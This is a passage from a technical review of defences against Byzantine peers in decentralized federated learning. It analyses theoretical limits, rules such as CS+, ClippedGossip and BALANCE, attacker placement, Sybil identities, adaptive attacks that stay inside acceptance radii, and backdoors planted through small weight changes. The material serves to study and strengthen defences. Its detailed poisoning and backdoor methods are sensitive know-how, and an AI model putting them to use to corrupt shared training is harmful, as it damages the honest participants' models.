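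Two numbers, b and μ, describe the network. If every link has the same weight, b is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest peer has. The algebraic connectivity μ measures how well connected the honest peers are to one another. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian matrix, which has each honest peer's number of honest neighbours on the diagonal and −1 wherever two honest peers share a link. If all H honest peers are linked to one another, μ equals H. For a chain of 17 honest peers, it is only 0.034.

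Gaucher and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee an improvement on all networks with a given b and μ unless

2b < μ

If every peer is linked to every other, honest peers must therefore outnumber Byzantine ones by more than two to one. This is the classic limit in distributed computing, where fewer than a third of the peers can be Byzantine.

*Achieving Optimal Breakdown for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, sketches the proof. It uses three cliques of equal size, one of them Byzantine, and links each peer to exactly b peers in each of the other two cliques. The honest graph then has μ = 2b, which is just too small. Each honest clique has as many links to the other honest clique as to the Byzantine one, and its peers cannot tell which is which, as in the two worlds.

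The size of the cliques makes no difference. With 100 peers in each and b = 1, every honest peer has 100 honest neighbours and one Byzantine neighbour, but still no rule can guarantee an improvement. A large honest majority in every neighbourhood is therefore not enough if most of those neighbours belong to the same tight group and provide no information from outside it.

Knowing b and μ is not enough to prove that a network with 2b ≥ μ is safe. Such a network may still be safe, and it might be possible to prove this from some other property of the graph.

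CS+, short for clipped sum, comes closest to the limit. Like ClippedGossip, it pulls distant models towards the peer's own, but it uses a radius that the peer can compute. The peer sets this radius to the 2b-th largest distance between its own model and its neighbours' models. At most b of the 2b farthest models come from attackers, so at least b honest models lie at that distance or beyond, and attackers cannot inflate the radius past them. For the six models used earlier, with two attackers, the fourth-largest distance is 1, so CS+ uses the same radius that worked well for ClippedGossip.

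CS+ has a guarantee whenever 4b < μ. The table shows how many Byzantine neighbours this condition and those for other rules allow in two networks. The first has 100 honest peers, all linked to one another. The second has two cliques of 13 honest peers, with each peer linked to eight in the other clique, so μ is 16.

| Rule | Condition | 100 honest peers, all linked | Two cliques of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
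| Limit for any rule | 2b < μ | 49 | 7 |
| CS+ | 4b < μ | 24 | 3 |
| ClippedGossip with the radius from its proof | 8b < μ | 12 | 1 |
| Dropping the b farthest neighbours | 8b < μ | 12 | 1 |
| IOS, in its earlier analysis | 8b√H ≤ μ | 1 | 0 |

The row for ClippedGossip uses the newer analysis, which gives a more favourable result than the method's original theorem. It also assumes the impractical radius that requires knowing who is honest. With a different radius that needs the same knowledge, clipping would reach the limit exactly, so the remaining gap comes from peers not knowing who is honest rather than from clipping itself. Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether a practical rule can close the gap.

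They also note that no fixed clipping radius can meet their definition of a robust rule. When honest models are very close together, a radius of 1 lets attackers push a peer much farther than honest neighbours can pull it back. This applies to the fixed radius He and colleagues used in most of their MNIST experiments.

Dropping the farthest neighbours, as UBAR also does in its first stage, has a weaker guarantee than CS+. Dropping an honest model removes its contribution entirely, while clipping it leaves a smaller contribution in the right direction.

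Gaucher and colleagues tested the difference on MNIST, using the network with two cliques of 13. They designed an attack called Spectral Heterogeneity, in which the Byzantine peers work out where the honest graph is easiest to cut in two and push the halves in opposite directions. It harmed ClippedGossip, the dropping rule and IOS more than two established attacks did, but CS+ held up well. They suggest the attack was so effective because the task was easy and the connections between the cliques were the main weakness.

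Even a successful round, which brings the honest peers closer together, can shift their average a little towards where the attackers want it. Over many rounds these shifts add up. In a poorly connected network the total can exceed the peers' initial disagreement, and they then agree closely on a model that is worse than what they had.

### Does a peer's own model replace the majority?

If attackers are a majority of a peer's neighbours, they can decide where the centre of the received models lies, which defeats Krum and the median. A peer that uses BALANCE compares each received model separately with its own, so attackers cannot make it reject an honest neighbour in this way.

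Fang and colleagues tested this in a network of 20 peers by raising the malicious share from zero to 80 per cent. They report that BALANCE was the only method to withstand attacks when half the peers were malicious. When 10 per cent of peers were malicious and trained on noisy images, UBAR's worst error rose to 0.90. BALANCE withstood the adaptive attack designed for it with up to 80 per cent of peers malicious.

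With 80 per cent of peers malicious, the network is far beyond the limit that Gaucher and colleagues prove. Only four peers are honest, so at least seven of each honest peer's ten neighbours are malicious. A graph of four peers has a μ of at most 4, while 2b is at least 14. The two findings are compatible because the limit concerns whether peers are guaranteed to gain from communicating, for every possible starting point and attack, while the experiment measured test error under particular attacks.

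A peer can always reject every neighbour's model and train alone, which gives an error of 0.29. For a network full of attackers, the relevant baseline is therefore 0.29, not the 0.90 error of a ruined model. If a peer's error is below 0.29, the improvement has to come from models it accepted.

Four honest peers also have much less to gain from one another, because together they hold only a fifth of the data. Since each peer has mostly one digit, at most four digits are well represented among them, and each of the others makes up about 2 per cent of a peer's images. Some of the benefit may even have come from the attackers. In the adaptive attack, malicious peers start from honest models and change them slightly, so a model that passes BALANCE's test can still contain much of what honest peers have learned. If the attackers sent nothing useful, the four honest peers could learn only from one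 another.

The number of attackers among a peer's neighbours also matters after the acceptance test. Suppose a peer has ten neighbours, the honest ones agree with it exactly, and every attacker sends a model at the edge of the acceptance radius r, all in the same direction. With α = 0.5, two attackers move the peer by 0.1r and eight move it by 0.4r. BALANCE caps the shift at 0.5r per round however many attackers there are, but more attackers still cause a larger shift within that cap.

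The defence still requires the honest peers to form a connected graph, which Fang and colleagues assume in both theorems. They call this condition critical because without it an honest peer might have only malicious neighbours. Such a peer would have a good reference model but no useful models to compare with it. Each honest neighbour that an attacker displaces is a greater loss when peers' data differ, a case the theorems don't cover.

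### Attackers who choose their place

An honest peer cannot check any of these conditions, since δ, γ, b and μ all depend on which peers are Byzantine. The same graph may be safe or unsafe depending on where the attackers are. Most experiments place them at random or in a fixed arrangement, but a real attacker may be able to choose which machines to break into.

Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, treat this choice as part of the attack. Their measure, Byzantine Placement Influence or BPI, adds up how much weight flows from Byzantine to honest peers during training:

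BPI = (1/H) · Σₜ Σᵢ Σₖ (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ

Here t runs over the rounds, i over the H honest peers and k over the Byzantine peers. The entry (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ is the share of peer k's model that reaches peer i after t rounds of plain averaging. Computing the measure requires only the graph and its weights, with no training.

In the ring of four peers with weights of one third, for example, a third of a peer's value has reached each of its neighbours after one round, and nothing has reached the peer opposite. After two rounds, the share is two ninths for each of the other three peers. BPI over two rounds is 0.78 if two adjacent peers are Byzantine and 1.11 if two opposite peers are. In the second arrangement, each honest peer also has only Byzantine neighbours, so the honest graph is disconnected.

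Trying every possible placement takes too long in larger networks. Gabrielli and Tolomei therefore add one attacker at a time where it raises BPI most, then swap the positions of one attacker and one honest peer until no swap raises BPI further. They tested the resulting placements in networks of 50 peers on MNIST, with five attackers planting a backdoor and honest peers using plain averaging for 30 rounds. The table shows the average attack success rate among honest peers for four of the six kinds of network.

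| Network | Random places | Peers with the most links | Places chosen by BPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free (a few hubs with many links) | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Core–periphery (a dense core of 10 peers, 40 around it) | 17% | 50% | 61% |
| Random geometric (links between peers that are close together) | 32% | 29% | 49% |
| Dragonfly (10 tight groups of 5, linked to one another) | 41% | 39% | 45% |

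Attackers do more damage by taking over the best-connected peers than by taking over random ones, but only in networks where a few peers are much better connected than the rest. An evaluation that places attackers at random badly understates the danger in those networks. Placement matters little in the dragonfly network, where all peers have similar positions.

Gabrielli and Tolomei also tried BALANCE on two of the 20-peer graphs that Fang and colleagues had used. With the four attackers in their original places, the backdoor succeeded 39.2 per cent of the time on a random graph and 16.0 per cent on a ring. When they used BPI to choose new places for the attackers, the rates rose to 99.8 and 82.4 per cent.

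These figures show that placement matters under BALANCE too, but Gabrielli and Tolomei didn't use its designers' settings. They used an acceptance factor of 1.5 instead of 0.3, so the radius shrank from 150 to 91 per cent of the norm of the peer's own model, instead of from 30 to 11 per cent. Even two unrelated models of equal norm would pass the test at the start. They also used a self-weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5, which gave neighbours more influence. A looser radius may have been necessary, because each peer trained on all its data between exchanges, which would have moved honest models farther apart. Still, a rate of 39 per cent with the original placement suggests that these settings had already weakened the defence.

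Each peer in the ring also has only two neighbours, so four attackers leave the honest graph connected only if they sit side by side. If they are evenly spaced, they split the 16 honest peers into four chains of four, with no honest path between the chains. An attacker who picks these positions violates the one condition on the graph that BALANCE still needs, which is that the honest peers are connected, and no acceptance radius can restore that connection.

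### One attacker, many identities

The conditions so far assume a fixed set of peers. In a Sybil attack, one attacker creates many identities. If anyone can join the network freely, the attacker can exceed any limit on the number of Byzantine peers. He et al. treat this as a separate problem and do not address it. They note that solutions without a central authority are difficult and sometimes rely on blockchains or on proof that each participant is a distinct person.

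In a peer-to-peer network, however, an identity is useful to an attacker only if honest peers link to it. A thousand invented peers behind a single link have only the influence of that link, so the attacker in the two-worlds proof could simulate an entire clique without gaining any weight. The danger arises when honest peers accept new neighbours freely. A peer with eight honest neighbours and one Byzantine neighbour loses its honest majority if the attacker opens eight more accounts and the peer accepts links to them all. Limiting who may become a neighbour therefore protects the second premise more directly than any way of scoring models.

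Another approach is to look for signs that several identities belong to the same attacker. FoolsGold, a defence for servers from *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), compares clients' contributions and lowers the learning rate of clients whose contributions are similar. It assumes that Sybils share a goal and so push the model in the same direction, while the contributions of honest clients with different data vary more. The server doesn't need to know how many attackers there are. FoolsGold reduced the effect of false labels and backdoors on four datasets of images, network traffic and product reviews.

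This reverses the first premise. Ergisi and colleagues note that defences against Byzantine clients treat similarity as harmless, while defences against Sybils treat it as a possible sign of collusion. Among the five models received in the earlier example, the highest cosine similarity that each has to any other is 1.000 for the two copies of M, 0.998 for A, 0.995 for B and 0.956 for D. A rule that trusts the least similar model most would rank D first, the honest neighbour with unusual data that nearly every other rule rejected. It would also rate A almost as suspicious as the colluders. Honest peers with similar data can look like Sybils, so FoolsGold includes a step that pardons some clients to reduce such false alarms. FoolsGold also assumes that at least one client is honest and scales the scores to make the highest 1, which would give one client full trust even if all of them were Sybils.

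PRODIGY is designed to use both signals, with separate scores for proximity and dissimilarity. It does not fully defend against Sybils, because the server must be given the number of Byzantine clients, and they must make up less than half of the total. An attacker who can create identities at will can exceed any such number. Ergisi and colleagues tested PRODIGY with 10 to 30 per cent Byzantine clients.

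Both rules were designed for a server that receives every contribution, but a peer receives only those of its neighbours. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) reports that FoolsGold's performance without a server depends heavily on the shape of the network. SybilWall, the paper's proposed improvement, was more resilient and more consistent across networks.

The shape matters because a peer can notice that two models are suspiciously alike only if it receives both. Suppose an attacker has ten identities. If all ten link to the same honest peer, they dominate its neighbourhood, but the peer can see that their models are too similar. If each links to a different honest peer, each of those peers has only one Byzantine neighbour and cannot compare the attacker's models with one another. This hides the similarity, but the attacker gives up local majorities, and each of its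 models has to do harm while staying within the range plausible for a single honest neighbour.

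## Attackers who keep their models within the accepted distance

An attacker who ignores the defence tends to send models distant enough for a distance test to catch. The third premise, that harmful models look different, is harder to uphold when the attacker knows the test and makes sure to pass it. Against attacks that aim to ruin accuracy, the defence's value then depends on how much harm a model within the accepted distance can do.

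### What an adaptive attacker knows

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and shapes its models to pass it. In BALANCE, a peer accepts any model within a shrinking radius of its own. To stay within that radius, the attacker needs the acceptance factor g, the decay rate κ, the planned number of rounds and the peer's own model. All peers share the first three in the standard set-up, so a malicious participant has them. Fang and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows every honest peer's local model.

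In peer-to-peer learning, a peer sends its own model to all its neighbours in every round. A malicious neighbour can wait for this message before sending its own, so it knows the exact model from which the peer will measure distances. If everyone must send at the same moment, the attacker can estimate the peer's model from earlier rounds. This puts the attacker at little disadvantage, according to *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2024).

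In training with a server, participants normally see only the combined model, so attackers have to guess what honest updates look like. Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, studied malicious clients that report to a common coordinator, which knows the server's defence and simulates it. The coordinator cannot see honest updates, so it estimates them from the updates its own clients compute before any tampering. Against MUD-HoG, a server defence that tracks each client's past gradients, the attack cut accuracy on MNIST from 92.62 to 9.22 per cent. A malicious peer in a serverless network has much less to guess, because honest neighbours send it their models directly.

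### How far accepted models can move a peer

Suppose that a share β of the models a peer accepts are malicious. Compare the peer's new model with the one it would have had if the attackers had simply sent back its own model. Each malicious model differs from the peer's own by at most the acceptance radius r, and together the malicious models make up a share (1 − α)β of the mix. The attackers can therefore shift the new model by at most

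(1 − α) · β · r

With BALANCE's default settings, the radius r starts at 30 per cent of the norm of the peer's model. If α = 0.5 and a fifth of the accepted models are malicious, they can shift the peer's model by at most 0.5 · 0.2 · 30 = 3 per cent of the norm in the first round. By the end, the radius shrinks to 11 per cent of the norm and the largest possible shift to 1.1 per cent.

These amounts look harmless, but there are 2,000 rounds. If the norm stays constant and every shift points the same way, the total is

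0.03 · (1 + e^(−1/2000) + e^(−2/2000) + …) ≈ 0.03 · 2000 · (1 − 1/e) ≈ 38 norms

Moving a model by one norm is enough to set all its parameters to zero, and it then gives the same answer to every input. At the maximum rate, attackers would cover that distance in 34 rounds if BALANCE's radius stayed fixed. Because the radius shrinks along with the norm, about 5 per cent of the norm would be left after 100 rounds. Attackers who increase the norm instead also widen the radius, so their total movement is not limited to 38 norms. At 3 per cent per round, the norm would double in about 24 rounds.

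The direction of the attackers' messages matters far more than the size of any single one. If the attackers shifted the peer by the maximum BALANCE accepts every round, but in a new random direction each time, the shifts would mostly cancel and leave it about 0.9 norms from where it started, compared with 38 when every shift points the same way. A single huge message does even less, because BALANCE rejects it.

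ClippedGossip also limits how far attackers can move a peer in each round. With a clipping radius of 1 and a Byzantine weight of 0.1, the limit is 0.1. For the MNIST network, whose norm is probably between 8 and 16, BALANCE's limit is 0.24 to 0.48 in the first round and 0.09 to 0.18 in the last, so BALANCE is, if anything, more permissive. However, an attacker can reach ClippedGossip's limit without knowing anything, because ClippedGossip clips distant models but still includes them in the average, whereas BALANCE discards them. BALANCE therefore looks better than clipping under ordinary attacks, but an adaptive attacker removes much of that advantage.

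### What pushes back

Nobody expects a real model to drift 38 norms, because two forces oppose the attackers.

When attackers move a model away from where its data would put it, the error rises and training pulls the model back. Suppose that each round of training undoes a fixed fraction c of the displacement. The model then settles at a displacement of one round's shift divided by c, where training undoes as much as the attackers add, so slower training helps the attackers. If training recovers a tenth of the distance per round, a shift of 3 per cent of the norm leads to a lasting displacement of 30 per cent. If it recovers a hundredth and the radius stays at its starting value, the displacement is three times the norm. At the MNIST learning rate of 0.0003, a single training step would need a gradient of length 800 to 1,600 to undo the largest first-round shift. With several local steps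 per round, each step could have a smaller gradient, but attackers can also choose directions in which the error rises slowly.

The other force is the honest neighbours. Take a peer whose honest neighbours all stay at 0 while attackers, again a fifth of the accepted models, always stand at distance r from the peer on the same side. If the peer is at x, mixing takes it to

0.5x + 0.5 · (0.8 · 0 + 0.2 · (x + r)) = 0.6x + 0.1r

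and it comes to rest at x = r/4, which is 7.5 per cent of the norm at the starting radius. The neighbours hold it there however long the attack lasts.

Averaging with honest neighbours corrects a peer's model only if the neighbours' models have not shifted too. In the MNIST network, about two of an honest peer's ten neighbours are malicious. If the attackers push all honest models in the same direction, those models shift together and still agree with one another. Averaging them then does not correct the shift, and only training counteracts it.

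The proofs for some clipping rules deal with this by tying the radius to how far apart the honest peers' models are. With the radius that He and colleagues use in their proof for ClippedGossip, the attackers' push shrinks as the honest models come together, and falls to zero when those models agree perfectly. Gaucher and colleagues point out that a fixed radius instead lets in a constant bias at every step, so repeated averaging can drift without limit.

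For their own rule, CS+, whose radius also follows the distances between models, Gaucher and colleagues bound the total. Let b be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours, μ the connectivity of the honest graph and q = 4b/μ. However many times the peers average, the squared shift of the honest average is at most

4q / (γ(1 − q)²)

times the average squared distance of the honest models from their mean at the start. Here γ is μ divided by the largest eigenvalue of the same Laplacian matrix, which makes it 1 when all honest peers are linked to one another. With 100 such peers, the factor is 0.38 for two Byzantine neighbours each and 4.4 for ten. So the drift stops, though possibly some way off. The bound covers averaging alone. In real training each local step creates fresh disagreement, and with it fresh room for the attackers.

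BALANCE's acceptance radius doesn't depend on how much the honest models differ. In the final round, a peer would accept any model whose distance from its own is at most 11 per cent of its own model's norm, even if all the honest models were identical.

### Hiding among honest models

The "a little is enough" attack, which Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg published in 2019, does not require the attacker to know the rule. Honest models differ from one another, so a malicious model can differ by a similar amount without standing out. The attacker estimates how widely the honest models spread and shifts the malicious model away from their average by less than that.

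These attackers are hard to detect because their models can be closer to an honest peer's model than other honest models are. Suppose that honest models lie at distance D from their average, each in a random direction, and that the attackers' models lie at D/2, all on the same side. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles, so an honest peer's model is about 1.41D from other honest models but only 1.12D from the attackers' models. Any rule that gives closer models higher trust scores will therefore score the attackers above honest peers.

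As before, the harm builds up over many rounds. If two of ten neighbours are attackers, they move the average by 0.1D in each round, while the honest neighbours' deviations combine into a random error of about 0.28D. This error hides the attack in any single round. If the honest deviations are independent from round to round, the attackers' total shift equals the accumulated random error after eight rounds and is 16 times as large after 2,000.

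In the MNIST tests by Fang and colleagues, this attack did little damage. It raised the worst error of plain averaging from 0.10 to 0.13 and that of the median from 0.14 to 0.18, and it left BALANCE at 0.10. They suggest that the attack is too generic for a network without a server. The tight clustering of the honest models probably also contributed. If a typical honest model was only about 0.1 from the average, attackers who stayed inside that spread used perhaps a tenth of the radius that BALANCE allowed them. The result is therefore little evidence of how BALANCE would handle attackers who use the full radius. On a denser MNIST network of 26 honest peers, each with six Byzantine neighbours, Gaucher and colleagues found that peers using clipping rules learned poorly under the attack at first but recovered later.

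In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's optimised attack, published in 2021, the attacker picks a harmful direction and moves an otherwise honest-looking model along it as far as the acceptance rule allows. Against a distance test, the malicious model ends up just inside the boundary. A larger radius therefore lets this attacker move the model further, but it doesn't help the "a little is enough" attack, which bases the size of its change on the spread of the honest models.

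Attacks designed for servers start from the average of the honest models. In a peer-to-peer network, the attacker can instead start from the model of the peer under attack and send each neighbour a different message, as Gaucher and colleagues do. Suppose the peer is 3 away from the honest average and the attacker wants a push of length 4 at right angles to the line between them. Starting from the average, the malicious model is 5 away from the peer. Starting from the peer, it is only 4 away, so the same push stays within a smaller accepted distance.

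### Pushing neighbours apart

Dissensus, which He and colleagues introduced along with ClippedGossip, attacks agreement between the peers without changing their shared direction. For each honest peer, the attacker adds up the differences between that peer's model and its honest neighbours' models. The sum points away from the neighbours' models, and the attacker pushes the peer's model that way. It pushes peers on opposite sides of the network in opposite directions, which is possible only because it can send each neighbour a different model.

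*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) derives the dissensus attack by assuming that the attacker tries to increase disagreement as much as possible in the next round. An attacker that plans further ahead does better to concentrate on differences that gossip averages away slowly, so the Spectral Heterogeneity attack pushes loosely linked halves of a network apart.

In the MNIST tests, the dissensus attack raised the worst error to 0.91 with plain averaging, 0.87 with median, 0.86 with trimmed mean and 0.23 with UBAR. BALANCE's worst error stayed at 0.10.

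Suppose a peer has two malicious neighbours and eight honest ones, whose average model is at distance h from the peer's own. The attackers exactly cancel the honest neighbours' influence if they place their models at distance 4h in the opposite direction. The peer then learns only from its own data, which gives an error of 0.29 on MNIST. Plain averaging had a much higher error, so the attackers must have placed their models well beyond the point of cancellation, where BALANCE can easily reject them.

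A milder attack might have worked better. If h was about 0.1 towards the end of training, cancellation would have required malicious models only 0.4 away, and BALANCE's radius was probably at least 0.9. An attacker who only wanted to isolate peers could then have stayed within the radius. Fang and colleagues don't report a version of dissensus scaled to fit it.

### BALANCE's own adaptive test

Fang and colleagues tested one attack built for BALANCE. It follows Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's approach, in which the attacker knows the rule and all honest models, and adds small perturbations to honest models so that they pass BALANCE's distance check. The table shows the highest test error among honest peers when 20 per cent of peers are malicious.

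| Data | BALANCE, no attack | BALANCE, adaptive attack | Plain averaging, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| MNIST, three digits per peer | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Clothing images | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Smartphone motion | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.48 |

The shrinking radius earns its place here. Under the adaptive attack on MNIST, a constant radius gave an error of 0.14 instead of 0.11.

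Fang and colleagues conclude that attackers lose their effect as they adapt to evade the defence. That is plausible for a single round, because a model close to an honest one can do only limited harm, but it doesn't follow for 2,000 rounds. The table also gives a reason to doubt that the attack did as much harm as the accepted distance allowed. BALANCE is the same as plain averaging when it accepts every model, so if every malicious and honest model had passed the test in every round, the same attack would have produced the same error under both rules. The error was 0.11 with BALANCE and 0.90 with plain averaging. Either BALANCE rejected malicious models in at least some rounds, which means the attack failed to evade it in those rounds, or the attackers sent different models to peers that used plain averaging.

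The test with 80 per cent of peers malicious supports the same conclusion. If malicious models make up that share of the accepted models, the maximum shift rises to 12 per cent of the norm per round, yet BALANCE withstood the attack. Perhaps training can absorb shifts of that size, but it seems more likely that the attackers didn't push steadily in one direction from the edge of the radius.

None of this shows that BALANCE would fail against a better attack. But designers have little reason to spend months breaking their own defence, and the BALANCE paper describes this attack in only a few sentences. A more convincing test would keep every malicious model just inside the radius in a fixed direction, repeat this for several directions, and report how far the honest models moved as well as their final error. The independent test by Gabrielli and Tolomei is not a substitute, because it used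 a backdoor and an acceptance factor five times as large.

### One attacker among nine peers

*Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso, 2023) reports a tougher independent test of ClippedGossip, with one malicious peer and eight honest ones. The peers trained on MNIST for 300 rounds, with the digits divided among them. The attacker knew every model and mixing weight in the network.

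Raynal and colleagues tried two attacks, both based on earlier work by Pasquini and colleagues. In the state-override attack, the malicious peer offsets what its neighbours receive from honest peers and steers them towards a model it has chosen, here all zeros. In the sandtrap attack, it does this to only one victim, so that the victim learns from nobody, and sends harmless models to everyone else.

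The experiments used two networks. In the torus, a grid whose edges wrap around, every peer has four neighbours. In the dumbbell, one peer connects two groups, and that peer was also the sandtrap's victim. The table gives the average accuracy of the honest peers' final models, in per cent.

| Network and clipping radius | No attack | State-override | Sandtrap: victim | Sandtrap: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
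| Torus, radius from the proof | 83.9 | 9.8 | 15.4 | 62.1 |
| Torus, fixed radius of 1 | 87.0 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 49.4 |
| Dumbbell, radius from the proof | 62.6 | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.3 |
| Dumbbell, fixed radius of 1 | 80.8 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 35.3 |

State-override made every honest peer's model no more accurate than guessing. The whole network reached the attacker's model within 150 rounds, and the attacker's direct neighbours reached it sooner. This timing is roughly what the step size predicts. The honest models started at a distance of roughly 9 from the target. With a fixed radius of 1 and a weight of one fifth, an attacker can move a neighbour by at most 0.2 per round, so the neighbour would need about 45 rounds at the fastest.

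The attack worked faster with the radius from the proof, even though that radius should have been the safer choice. The radius grows with the distances between honest models, which the attack increased. Early in training it rose to as much as 1,000 times its normal value. So a radius that stops attackers when honest peers agree can speed up the attack if the attackers first make those peers disagree.

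The attack may not contradict the theory behind ClippedGossip. Raynal and colleagues write that their set-up meets all of the method's assumptions, but this is doubtful. The guarantee needs a Byzantine weight that is small compared with the square of the spectral gap, and one attacker among four neighbours is a large share. Both of their graphs fail the later condition from Gaucher and colleagues, 2b < μ. On the torus, each of the attacker's neighbours has b = 1, and removing the attacker leaves an honest graph with μ = 2, so the condition just fails. On the dumbbell, where a single honest peer connects the two groups, μ is at most 1 and the condition fails clearly.

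He and colleagues don't seem to have published a direct reply, but they could fairly respond that the attack succeeded on networks that the guarantee doesn't cover. That would not be very reassuring, because small, sparse networks are a natural setting for peer-to-peer learning, and on these two networks one participant out of nine was enough for the attack to succeed.

A better reason for caution is how much the attacker must know. To cancel the honest neighbours' contributions, it needs every model the victim receives, so it must be linked to all of the victim's neighbours. Raynal and colleagues argue that this is realistic where peers can choose their own neighbours. Where they can't, the attacker must use the slower method of pushing steadily from the edge of the radius, which requires only the victim's own model.

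### Whether removing the server helps the attacker

Raynal and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that learning without a server is always less robust than learning with one. They give three reasons.

A server averages the models of all participants, so one attacker among nine contributes one model out of nine. On a ring, each peer averages its own model with those of its two neighbours, so an attacker contributes one of the three models that each of its neighbours averages. When Raynal and colleagues ran the dissensus attack against plain averaging, the honest peers' models ended up farthest apart on a ring and closest together when all honest peers were linked to one another. More links reduce the attacker's influence, but linking every peer to every other makes the number of messages grow with the square of the number of peers.

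The attacker can also send different messages to different neighbours, whereas a server receives one message from it and sends everybody the same result. To isolate this effect, Raynal and colleagues compared a server with a network in which every peer hears from every other. The attacker returned slightly noisy copies of what it had received. Under plain averaging, the peers' models ended up less accurate than the server's, although the attacker had the same weight in both cases.

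Finally, a peer sees its neighbours' individual models, and a participant in server-based training normally sees only the combination.

The argument is strongest for sparse networks. When Raynal and colleagues repeated the noisy-copy test with two robust rules, ClippedGossip and the geometric median, accuracy in the fully linked network stayed above 75 per cent and was extremely close to the server's. Both rules failed on the ring. The phrase "always less robust" therefore overstates what they found, at least for that attack. The comparison also assumes an honest server, and avoiding the need to trust a server is a main reason for using peer-to-peer learning.

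### Room to learn and room to attack

Raynal and Troncoso generalise from these findings that attackers can exploit any difference between models that a distance test accepts so that peers can learn from each other.

Their proof runs roughly as follows. Suppose a peer could choose a reference model, a distance measure and a radius such that every model inside the radius was beneficial and every model outside it was harmful. To make that choice, the peer would have to know what a good model looks like. It could then search inside the radius for a good model by itself, however slowly, and wouldn't need its neighbours. A peer that does need its neighbours therefore can't separate beneficial models from harmful ones perfectly, and some harmful models will pass.

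The experiment accompanying the proof used ClippedGossip in a fully connected network of 20 peers, two of them malicious, over 50 rounds of MNIST training. With a radius of 0.5, the attackers made very slow progress, but the honest peers learned nothing in 50 rounds even without an attack. With a radius of 1, the honest peers learned something and the attackers got part of the way to their target. With a radius of 5, the honest peers learned quickly without an attack, but under attack their models ended up close to the attackers' target.

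Attackers can also exploit a radius that adapts to the observed distances. Using dissensus, they nearly tripled it, which according to Raynal and Troncoso also tripled the speed of any attack that followed. Raynal and Troncoso's version of the radius counts all neighbours, including the attackers. If the peer has assumed a high enough number of attackers, they can't inflate the practical substitute proposed by He and colleagues, or the radius in CS+, just by sending distant models, but they can still inflate it indirectly by driving honest peers' models apart.

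The proof rules out only a perfect test, which is weaker than Raynal and Troncoso's conclusion that distance-based rules can be robust only by giving up all gains from learning. A peer using an imperfect test can still do better than it would alone if honest neighbours improve its model more than attackers damage it. Whether they do depends on the attackers' weight, the graph and the speed of training, and testing three values of the radius on one network can't settle it in general. The experiment does show that a smaller radius slows both honest peers and attackers, so it delays the damage more than it prevents it.

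Raynal and Troncoso also attacked a model that predicts diabetes from medical data, with two malicious participants out of ten. They tested three defences: ClippedGossip, which ran without a server, and Multi-Krum and RoFL, which used one. RoFL limits the length of each update. Under attack, all three produced models that predicted "no diabetes" for everyone. The error rate was only 32 per cent, because 68 per cent of the people in the test data didn't have the disease. This matched the best result in the study from which they took the task, so anyone who checked only the error rate would have concluded that the defences had worked.

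## Hidden behaviours that distance does not reveal

An attacker who wants to ruin a model's accuracy has to change the model a lot, and further training counteracts the change because it causes errors. A backdoor requires neither a large change nor a rise in errors, and honest peers have no inputs containing the trigger that would reveal it. Two models can therefore be close together and agree on every ordinary image, even though one of them gives the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appears.

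### How a small change can hide a behaviour

A simple model can score how likely an image is to show a 7 by multiplying the brightness of each of 784 pixels by a weight and adding up the results. In MNIST images the corner pixels are black, which counts as 0, so their weights don't affect the score of any ordinary image. If an attacker raises the weights of nine corner pixels by 1 each, this moves the model a Euclidean distance of √9 = 3. An image in which those nine pixels are white, which counts as 1, then gains 9 points. If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds, the odds of a 7 rise by a factor of about 8,000.

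A random change of the same length, spread over all the weights, would typically alter the score of a digit with 100 white pixels by about 1. A distance test treats the two changes alike because both have length 3.

Honest training doesn't undo the attacker's change either. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the brightness of its pixel, so the altered weights have zero gradient on ordinary images, and only mixing with clean models reduces them. In a real network, most parameters affect many inputs, so honest training does weaken a backdoor, but slowly. Large networks also have more places to hide one. McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, point out that honest updates vary widely across many dimensions, and that small, well-placed shifts can change behaviour disproportionately.

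### The first peer-to-peer experiments

Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) showed in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* that a few attackers can plant a backdoor. They trained 60 peers to recognise handwritten digits, with three of the peers malicious. By the time the honest models had reached 97 per cent accuracy, the backdoor worked on about 99 per cent of images containing the trigger. Placing the attackers at well-connected peers roughly doubled the success rate earlier in training, when accuracy was 90 to 93 per cent, but made little difference by the end.

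Standard defences did badly in a test with six malicious peers. A trimmed mean that dropped the highest and lowest values left the backdoor's success rate at 100 per cent. Clipping all updates to the same maximum length of 0.25 cut the success rate to about 40 per cent but greatly reduced accuracy, and looser limits let the backdoor through.

Syros and colleagues therefore used two limits, 0.1 for neighbours' updates and 1 for the peer's own. After 200 rounds the backdoor no longer worked and accuracy was 96 per cent. They chose the limits by trying several values. They left the study of attackers who know the defence to future work.

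### The BackDFL benchmark

Attackers have since found subtler methods. BackDFL (Bouchiha et al., August 2026) compares 13 defences under the same conditions. Its main experiment has 20 peers with ten neighbours each, and three peers (15 per cent) are malicious. The attack runs from round 30 to round 60. Peers start from different models and train for five passes over their own data between exchanges. The datasets are CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Each is tested once with similar data at every peer and once with data that differs between peers.

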